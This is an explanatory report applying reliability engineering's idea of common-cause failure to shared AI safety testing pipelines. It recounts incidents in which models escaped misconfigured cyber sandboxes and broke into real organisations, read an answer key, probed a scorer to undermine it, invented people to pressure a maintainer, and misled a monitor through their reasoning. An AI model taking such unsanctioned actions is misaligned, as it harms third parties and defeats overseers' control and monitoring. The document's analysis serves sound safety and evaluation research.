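# Common-Cause Failures in Shared AI Safety Testing Infrastructure

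## How AI models are tested and what a common-cause failure is

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more components fail in the same period. Engineers developed the idea for equipment such as the backup pumps of nuclear plants, but it also applies to the safety testing of AI models, where companies, outside firms and governments often use the same software. Suppose a test measures whether AI models can break into a computer, but a bug in the grading program makes it record every attempt as unsuccessful. If ten models from five companies take the test, all ten will appear harmless. Even together, these results are no evidence that the models are harmless, because the grader would have cleared any model. Testing an eleventh model or repeating the first ten tests would not reveal the bug.

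### A cyber test from prompt to verdict

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and a published test result: the tasks, harness, sandbox, model endpoint, grader, logs and report. A capture-the-flag test shows how these parts fit together. The tester hides a short string of text (the flag) on a computer, and the model has to find it by hacking. There is a complete example in the documentation for *Inspect*, a free framework for testing AI models that the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. *Inspect* comes with more than 200 ready-made tests.

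The task consists of a prompt and a correct answer, which here is the flag. The prompt gives the model the role of a capture-the-flag player, the format of the flag and an instruction to explore the system.

The harness is the software that gives the model this prompt and its tools, then runs a loop. The model reasons and writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. In the documented example, the model gets three tries at the answer and 30 messages in all. Such limits can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's guide for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), cites a cyber test in which the AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance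 improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

The model's commands run inside the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that must contain everything the task needs and keep the commands from reaching anything outside it. Isolation matters more when the tools are more powerful. For example, the sandbox for Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in the same shared library, contains Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with hacking tools.

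The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the harness reaches it through the model endpoint. The endpoint determines which version of the model responds and which safeguards are on. The tester selects a model by typing its name into the command that starts the test, so switching to another company's model changes only one line. The tasks, harness, sandbox and grader stay the same. This is convenient, but it also means that one fault in these shared components can affect the tests of many models.

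After the model submits an answer, the grader decides whether it is correct. A simple text search is enough to check a flag. Free-form answers need judgement, so testers often use another AI model to grade them. *Inspect*'s standard grader for factual answers uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the tester chooses a different model.

Logs keep the messages, commands and scores so that people can check afterwards how the model arrived at its answer. But the harness writes the logs, so a fault in the harness can damage the record people would need to find it. For example, the AI Security Institute's change list for *Inspect* includes a fix for a bug that dropped sandbox events from some tasks while another task was suppressing its own.

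Finally, someone writes a report that uses the scores to make a claim about the model. OpenAI's guide recommends that reports state what the test was supposed to establish, which harness and budget the testers used, and how they checked for distortions. Readers need this information partly because the terms used in cyber tests are counterintuitive. "Correct" means that the model has a dangerous ability, so "incorrect" is the reassuring result. If a test breaks without anyone noticing and returns "incorrect", readers can easily mistake the failure for evidence that the model is safe.

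### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models first. At OpenAI, an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend, can block a new model from use even inside the company. Developers also publish scores as evidence of safety. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both percentages depend on what the grader counts as a refusal.

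Outside organisations add their own tests. METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in evaluating advanced models, have examined OpenAI's models with access to records of the models' reasoning. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing firm Irregular judged that using the model offensively could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

Governments also test AI models. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute describes testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or "cyber range". The network's builders had reviewed its security design and planted no deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model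 because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Results like these can affect both how a developer classifies a model's risk and what advice people outside the laboratory receive. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal. While GPT-6 Astra was awaiting release, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations could not rule out this level. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported, alongside the Zero Energy result, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess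 their resilience now. Organisations that follow this advice have no practical way to inspect the cyber range themselves.

### Common-cause failure in a power plant

The US nuclear guideline NUREG/CR-5485 sets four criteria for a common-cause failure:

1. Two or more components fail, or work less well than they should.
2. They do so within a period that matters, meaning close enough together to put the system's job in doubt.
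3. The failures come from one cause and one coupling mechanism, which is whatever carries the cause to all of the components.
4. The failures lie inside the component boundary, the line that analysts draw in advance around what counts as part of the component.

A plant might have two standby pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. This is redundancy, which means having several components for one job so that the job still gets done if one of them fails. If each pump fails to start once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

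Now suppose the maintenance manual lists the wrong grade of oil, and a technician fills both pumps with it on the same afternoon. Both pumps seize at the next emergency. The root cause is the error in the manual, because correcting it would prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is the design, manual and technician that the pumps have in common, which let the error reach both. The figure of one in 10,000 was always wrong for this plant because it left out every cause that the pumps share. Engineers describe the size of that omission with the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the rest of its group.

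Separating root cause from coupling factor is useful because engineers can act on either one. They can correct the manual, but only once somebody has noticed the mistake. They can also have different people service the pumps a month apart, which gives some protection against mistakes that nobody has found yet. Diversity, which means building redundant components differently, reduces the coupling further. The plant could replace one pump with a steam-driven model from another manufacturer, with its own oil and manual, though both pumps might still draw water from the same tank.

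The fourth criterion is the least intuitive. Analysts usually draw the boundary of a pump so that it excludes the outside power supply, and they model the loss of power as a separate event. If a dead power line stops both pumps, the plant has lost both to one cause, but under this model the loss is not a common-cause failure. The term covers only dependence that the model does not already include as a separate event. The number of common-cause failures therefore depends on where analysts choose to draw the boundary.

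### What counts as a failure in AI testing

For AI testing, the natural "component" is one test of one model, such as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, and its boundary includes the whole evaluation pipeline. If 50 tests use the same harness, it falls inside 50 boundaries, and one bug in it can cause 50 failures. A strict plant analyst might object that this is one shared part failing once, like the power line. Either description works, but the wide boundary has the advantage of matching what people rely on, which is the test result rather than whether a piece of software works.

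The "period that matters" needs more adjustment. Pumps have to fail in the same emergency to endanger a plant, but people keep using a test result long after the test. Two evaluations run six months apart can count as failing together if a company relies on both when deciding whether to release a model. The period therefore lasts until someone corrects the results or stops relying on them.

A test of a model can fail in one of the following ways.

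A **false pass** occurs when a test clears a model that has the dangerous ability or behaviour being tested for. A change to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a set of capture-the-flag tests from Google DeepMind, shows how ordinary engineering can lead to one. Before February 2026, the test raised an error if the grader could not read the flag from the sandbox. Since then, it has marked the model's answer incorrect and attached an explanation. The change is defensible, and anyone who reads the explanations can find the affected cases. But in a simple count of solved challenges, a failure caused by a broken sandbox now looks the same as one caused by the model's inability to hack.

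A test can also give a false pass without a bug, for example if its token limit is too low for the model to show an ability. The AI Security Institute, working with Irregular, found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations typically allow, and that the larger budgets let them solve some tasks for the first time. In the nuclear guideline's terms, a test with too low a limit is degraded, because it catches some dangerous models and misses others. If a whole field adopts the same customary limit, that custom is a coupling factor, even among testers who share no code.

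A **false alarm** occurs when a test indicates a danger that the model does not pose. According to OpenAI's guide, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", roughly the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An overestimate like this is a false alarm in the full sense only if a decision depends on a threshold between the two estimates.

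**Loss of containment** occurs when a model's actions reach beyond the sandbox or the limits that the testers set. The closest official definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for AI developers from the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance so far on securing test sandboxes. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the policies, controls or security measures that their operator imposed. This definition is wider than loss of containment in that it covers an agent that disables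 its monitor without leaving the sandbox. It is also narrower, because it may exclude a case in which a tester's mistake points an obedient model at a real company's server. The harm then occurs outside the sandbox, but it is debatable whether the model did anything uninstructed.

Loss of containment also differs from the other failures because the score may still be accurate. The damage is to third parties, and correcting the report later does not undo it. Loss of containment can also be a common-cause failure, as in 2026, when one misconfigured test environment affected models from several companies.

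### Two structures of sharing

Tests can share parts in two ways. In one, a single harness tests many models. METR, for instance, moved its time-horizon tests from its earlier framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, and re-evaluated models under the new setup. The AI Security Institute uses a common set of sandboxing tools for Inspect, and has also helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with them. If every model faces the same tasks under the same conditions, a difference in scores more plausibly reflects a difference between the models. But a shared fault can make every score wrong without changing the ranking. If a message limit cuts all the models short, for example, the model that is best at hacking might still rank first, so the results would look sensible.

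Zero Energy is a small example, with one range and three models. The setup error was in the test environment, so it could affect multiple runs. By contrast, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 runs when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The institute lost one data point to that problem, and the other 11 were unaffected. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time. If it had the same head start as the newer models, the error alone was not enough to get a model into the network, although it may still have made the job faster or cheaper.

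In the other arrangement, several tests of one model share a part. For example, a developer, an outside firm and a government institute may all test a model through an endpoint that the developer controls. If that endpoint serves the wrong version, or leaves on a safeguard that the testers believe is off, all three can produce the same false pass. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests, just as a second pump gives less protection against loss of cooling if one fault can stop both pumps.

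Testers may also share a harness on purpose. OpenAI asks outside groups that measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a bare interface can make a model look weaker than it is in ordinary use. This is a sensible remedy for one source of false passes, but it also makes the evaluations less independent of each other. Tests within one organisation can share a harness too. The AI Security Institute has used a single package, Inspect Cyber, for everything from basic capture-the-flag challenges to simulated national infrastructure, so a fault in the package could affect both easy and hard tests of the same model.

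Tests that differ more can produce conflicting results, and the conflict is informative. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In the institute's test on Zero Energy, a network that its builders had also hardened, the same model got in on every run it completed. Both findings could be right, because the targets were different and the institute's test gave the model a head start and had no defenders. If both organisations had used the same range with the same setup error, their results would not have conflicted.

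## One misconfigured test environment and several companies' models

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' computer systems while taking cybersecurity tests in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but the environments had it, so a model looking for a fictional target could find a real one. The three companies are competitors that train their models separately, but they used the same supplier for these tests.

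### How the fault came to light

The earliest known incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. More followed from April, but nobody noticed any of them until an unrelated event prompted a search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

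Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models, according to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic made a public disclosure on 30 July, and OpenAI did so on 4 August. Meta followed on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The last incident to be disclosed was the one from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR and disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

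At a conference in November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The correction came about six months after the first known incident, so a delay in noticing a shared fault can matter much more than the time needed to fix it.

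Mann first reported the Meta case in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing anonymous sources who named the model and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The other entries below come from the developers' own reports.

| Company and model | Runs | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
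| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data; one run also deleted a user account |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Anthropic, internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
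| OpenAI, model undisclosed | Undisclosed | Exploited a real website and used credentials that it found |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Undisclosed | Broke into a company and changed its internal systems |

### What went wrong

The environments should have been sealed, but they were open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a further mistake in one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that no real business uses such a name, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions gave the name and the internal addresses where it should look for the target. In most runs the model stayed at those addresses, but in a handful it went to the real domain.

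The duplicate name explains why Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model attacked the sites they did, but a different name would not have prevented Anthropic's other three incidents. Mythos 5 did its damage through a public software registry, the internal research model scanned the network around its target, and Opus 4.6 found an unrelated third party's machine. The missing isolation is the better candidate for the root cause, because a sealed environment would have prevented all three incidents and made the duplicate name harmless.

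The main coupling factor was Irregular, which used the same kind of environment, the same staff and the same procedures for competing customers. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, the one awaiting release and a baseline for comparison, so even one customer's order can put several models into the same faulty environment. It usually delivers results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to inspect a setup by hand. Developers across the field also customarily switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability, which removed a barrier that might have stopped the attacks after isolation had failed.

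In several of Anthropic's incidents, the model left the exercise only after it got stuck, so the open connection alone did not cause the intrusion. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. The internal research model lost its target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The seven runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a run could last longer than its target machine.

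Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised the problem and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times. The January incident therefore involved faults in two organisations' systems. Irregular's environment failed to contain the model, and Anthropic's harness kept it working on a task it could no longer complete.

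Anthropic said that either company could have checked every path to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the runs, or reviewed transcripts and network traffic more thoroughly afterwards. The prompts could also have listed which systems were in scope, a simple change that Anthropic thinks would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

Irregular says that the incidents were hard to spot because a hacking test produces a lot of suspicious activity even when it is working properly. They also tended to begin late, often hundreds of turns into a run. This is a fair explanation for missing them in transcripts, but it is less persuasive for network traffic. If an environment is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to the outside is an error, so a monitor can flag it without determining whether the model is hacking the right target.

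### How the companies explain it

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and also calls it a misconfiguration. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular says it unintentionally gave these tests internet access, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access because real attackers use the internet.

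The choice of word affects the remedy. If an engineer forgot a setting, an automatic check could catch the omission. But if the two companies had different ideas about whether the environment should have internet access, the environment could match Irregular's specification and pass the same check. To catch the disagreement, somebody would have to compare the specification with the customer's prompt. Irregular seems to accept at least part of this second explanation, since the first lesson on its list is to document each challenge's setup and agree on it with the customer.

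The companies also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the publicly reported matter to a single scenario and says the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Its spokesperson told Martin that the three companies had experienced "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). But Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different scenario, and the January incident came from another challenge in Irregular's environment.

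These accounts are compatible if Irregular is referring to the duplicate name, which did belong to one scenario. Its article concentrates on that case, but briefly mentions that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls. However, "a single scenario" is too narrow a description of the missing isolation. The strongest evidence is that Opus 4.6 left in January through the same network path that the internal research model later used in a different challenge. This suggests that the weakness was in the environment and persisted between tests.

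If the fault was in one scenario, Irregular could disable that scenario and search its logs, but if it was in the environment, every test that any customer ran there needs checking. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, so the size of the common-cause group is unknown.

### Why the counts do not give a failure rate

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate for Irregular's faulty environments, because the total also includes runs elsewhere. If only 5,000 of the runs had taken place in those environments, for example, the rate there would be about one in 830. The January run cannot simply be added as a seventh case, because it came from transcripts outside the original set.

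Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence that the company has not overlooked many more, but the total is not a better denominator for calculating how often such incidents occur, because it includes training runs and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking.

Irregular reports a figure of "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations" but does not define "advanced" or give the number of incidents or simulations. OpenAI and Meta have published no totals. The count also depends on whether it covers developers, incidents, or runs. Three developers were affected, Anthropic alone had four incidents, and there were at least nine runs if OpenAI and Meta had one each. Four of those runs involved the same model attacking the same company in the same scenario, so they are much weaker evidence about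 the general rate than four unrelated runs would be.

A more basic problem is that these figures count the runs in which a model attacked somebody, whereas the shared fault was the missing isolation. In an open environment, isolation had failed in every run, including those in which the model never tried to leave. Nobody has published the two numbers a useful estimate would need: the share of runs with an open connection, and the share of those runs in which the model used it to attack a real system.

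### Is it a common-cause failure?

The Irregular case fits the nuclear guideline's four criteria reasonably well. Containment failed in tests of at least six models from three companies, and the sandbox lies within the component boundary.

The failures in January and July belong to one period of exposure because nobody repaired the test environment between them, and at least one route to the internet was available in both months. If a pump failed in January, mechanics repaired it, and another pump failed in July, an analyst would usually treat the failures as separate events. With a loss of containment, unlike a wrong score, the period of exposure ends when somebody closes the connection.

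The remaining criterion is a single cause with a single coupling mechanism. Here the cause is the missing isolation, and the coupling mechanism is the environment Irregular used for all three companies. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which has published the most detail. For OpenAI and Meta, it rests largely on Irregular's investigation. Irregular has a commercial interest in describing the incidents as one problem that it has already fixed, but OpenAI and Meta gave the same explanation, and neither has an obvious reason to protect Irregular.

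Other incidents from the same summer also involved models that went where they should not have. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the Hugging Face breach together with industry-wide patterns, which is reasonable for a policymaker who wants to know how AI agents behave. Separating the incidents by cause matters for reliability analysis, because repairing Irregular's environment would have prevented none of the following three.

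#### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. It found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

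This case appears to closely resemble the Irregular case, except that the internet access was deliberate. The institute wanted agents to be able to download tools, as human attackers do, but had not told them to avoid using the connection for anything else. It later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. The misconfiguration here was in the task prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. The institute does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their scope in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

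The case still qualifies as a common-cause failure, though a less clear one. Tests of two companies' models exceeded their limits within three days, in one evaluation, under the same permissive design. A bad design decision can be a root cause even if engineers implement it perfectly. However, the results were very uneven:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
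| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public view. This is a cascade, in which one failure helps cause the next, and it differs from a common cause acting on both models directly. Separate sandboxes did not prevent it because all the agents could reach the same public website.

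*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

#### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, read the answer key to a test it was taking. The sandbox's allowlist, which specifies the outside addresses a model may contact, was permissive enough for the model to reach the key.

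As in the Irregular case, a network setting gave the model more access than the test required. But this is one known failure in one model's test, so it does not meet the first criterion. It would become a common-cause failure if other models took the test with the same allowlist and also read the key. Even if they did not read it, their tests would be degraded, and somebody would have to check the transcripts before trusting the scores.

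Copying the answers also has a different consequence, because it gives the model a higher score than its ability justifies. In a test of dangerous abilities, the inflated score is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false pass. The copying need not harm any third party, and testers can correct the score by rerunning the test with a stricter list.

#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models were in an isolated environment with no open connection. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through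 an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigators also looked at why the agents attacked. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Platformer quotes, wrote that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn more about the program that scored them so that they could find better ways to undermine it. They were not after the answer keys. Much of this effort was pointless, because the agents worried that the scorer would inspect their transcripts, and it did not.

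Within OpenAI, the breach formally meets the criteria for a common-cause failure, because many runs failed in the same few days and shared a flawed environment that was inside the boundary. But the term usually describes a cause acting on passive components, and the most important part of this breach is that the agents searched for the flaw, exploited it and told each other what they had found. Through the message board, one agent's discovery became a method for hundreds of others, so the breach was at least partly a cascade. It was not the same failure as Irregular's, and other companies' models had no part in it.

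The cases do share weak supervision. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," an expert told Scientific American. This is somewhat unfair to the AI Security Institute, whose general security monitoring did catch its incident, although it had no monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the magazine that the institute's experiment was reasonable practice but should have had such monitoring from the start. The lack of monitoring let each incident continue for longer, but it did not cause the open connection or the misleading prompt, so it is better understood as a missing defence than as the common cause of all these incidents.

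### Was it the harness or the model?

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been misinformed about their situation. They had been instructed to capture a flag and told that they had no internet access. It is arguably reasonable for a model that believes this to treat a realistic website as part of the exercise.

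Six weeks later, Anthropic had largely changed its mind. It concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. The company also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

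The evidence is most troubling for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output that the model had seen during the incident to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell a real system from a test, but did not use that ability after it had committed to a plan.

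Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It gave up on publishing the package only when an added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. This behavior is hard to explain as an honest mistake caused by a bad prompt.

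Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, so more evidence that it was real made no difference. In replays, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. After Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the site without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

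The internal research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It may have stopped the first time by luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

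Another experiment with the same model supports the harness explanation. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it thought the environment had broken. The model then quit within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target disappeared. A working exit would probably have prevented this incident, despite the model's biased reasoning. Opus 4.6 had tried to use such an exit in January.

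Irregular concludes that the case it examined reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site had poor security and most leading models could have broken into it. This is convincing about capabilities. The claim about behaviour is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiments, or with the AI Security Institute's results, in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in a much larger share of runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

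Responsibility can also fall on the developer that ordered the test. Two days after Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter with questions about Meta's own containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has accepted a similar criticism of its training. It had prepared exercises that teach a model to accept that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, a decision it now calls a mistake. It made that decision partly because staff found the version without the exercises more usable.

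The Irregular case is still a common-cause failure, because a shared cause does not have to affect every component equally. If a technician puts the wrong oil in two pumps of different makes, one might seize at once and the other might run badly for a week. The oil is the common cause of both faults, though it is still useful to know which pump tolerates it better. Similarly, the chance that a test harms an outsider depends on how likely the environment is to be open and on what the model does when it is. Closing the connection brings the risk from that route close to zero for every model, including ones not yet tested, while better training reduces it for one model at a time.

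Anthropic tried to measure this difference by recreating a misconfigured challenge in simulation and giving it to several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because the program running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Some models also correctly thought they were in a simulation. Still, the comparison suggests that one fault can cause very different amounts of harm depending on the model.

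The model's behaviour can also weaken a defence meant to be separate from it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The monitor could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated, and it treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The original monitor was therefore not an independent second barrier, because the same false premise could mislead both it and the model.

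Good configuration may protect less as models become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Irregular thinks that existing safeguards, properly implemented, could prevent most incidents of the kind it experienced, but that this may not hold for stronger models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. An outside investigation is valuable here because the companies best placed to explain the failure may also be to blame for it.

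## How faults in shared test software distort many results

Shared faults distort models' scores more often than they let models out of a test. Irregular's open environments let models out, but did not necessarily make their scores wrong. Testers have documented distorted scores from shared faults at every stage of the evaluation pipeline. Most of the cases come from mathematics and programming tests, probably because more people rerun and check them. But safety tests use the same kinds of harnesses, endpoints and graders, so they are open to the same faults.

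### What a score consists of

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

observed score = ability + harness effect + interaction + noise

Ability is what the model would score in a test without faults. The harness effect is the number of points the harness adds to or subtracts from every model's score. The interaction is a further effect that depends on the pairing of model and harness, for example when one model cannot use a tool that the others can. Noise is random variation between runs. A wrong answer key, an endpoint setting or a grader can also have its own effect and interaction, which are added to the sum in the same way.

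What counts as a model's ability is partly a convention, since no model can take a test without some harness. For a test of dangerous abilities, a sensible reference point is what the model could do in the best harness a capable attacker could build.

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The test harness has a time limit that is too short, which lowers every model's score by 15 percentage points. It also misreads some of model A's commands, which lowers that model's score by another 12 points.

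| Model | Ability | Score with the short time limit | Score with both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| B | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The time limit preserves the ranking but produces two false passes, because A and B both drop below the threshold. The misread commands also put B ahead of A. Someone who knows the models well might find that order suspicious but would have no such clue from the uniform loss of 15 points.

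Repeating the test reduces random variation but not the error caused by the fault. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of 4/√*n*, or 0.4 points for 100 runs. If the short time limit is the only fault, one run of model A gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 53%, which includes the threshold, so a careful tester would hesitate. A hundred runs narrow the interval to about 44% to 46%, and the tester becomes confident that the model is safe, although its ability is 60%.

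In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects tests of AI models, ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. The questions were the same, so luck in choosing them cannot explain the gap. Epoch attributes it to different settings, but could not identify which ones because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and other details.

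Noise can also look like a harness effect. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). Epoch said the differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presented this range as an example of how configuration changes results.

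Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. They criticise the usual practice of publishing these rates without confidence intervals. Adding intervals would help, but an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random error, so it can still exclude the true value when the test harness is faulty.

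### Wrong and unsolvable tasks

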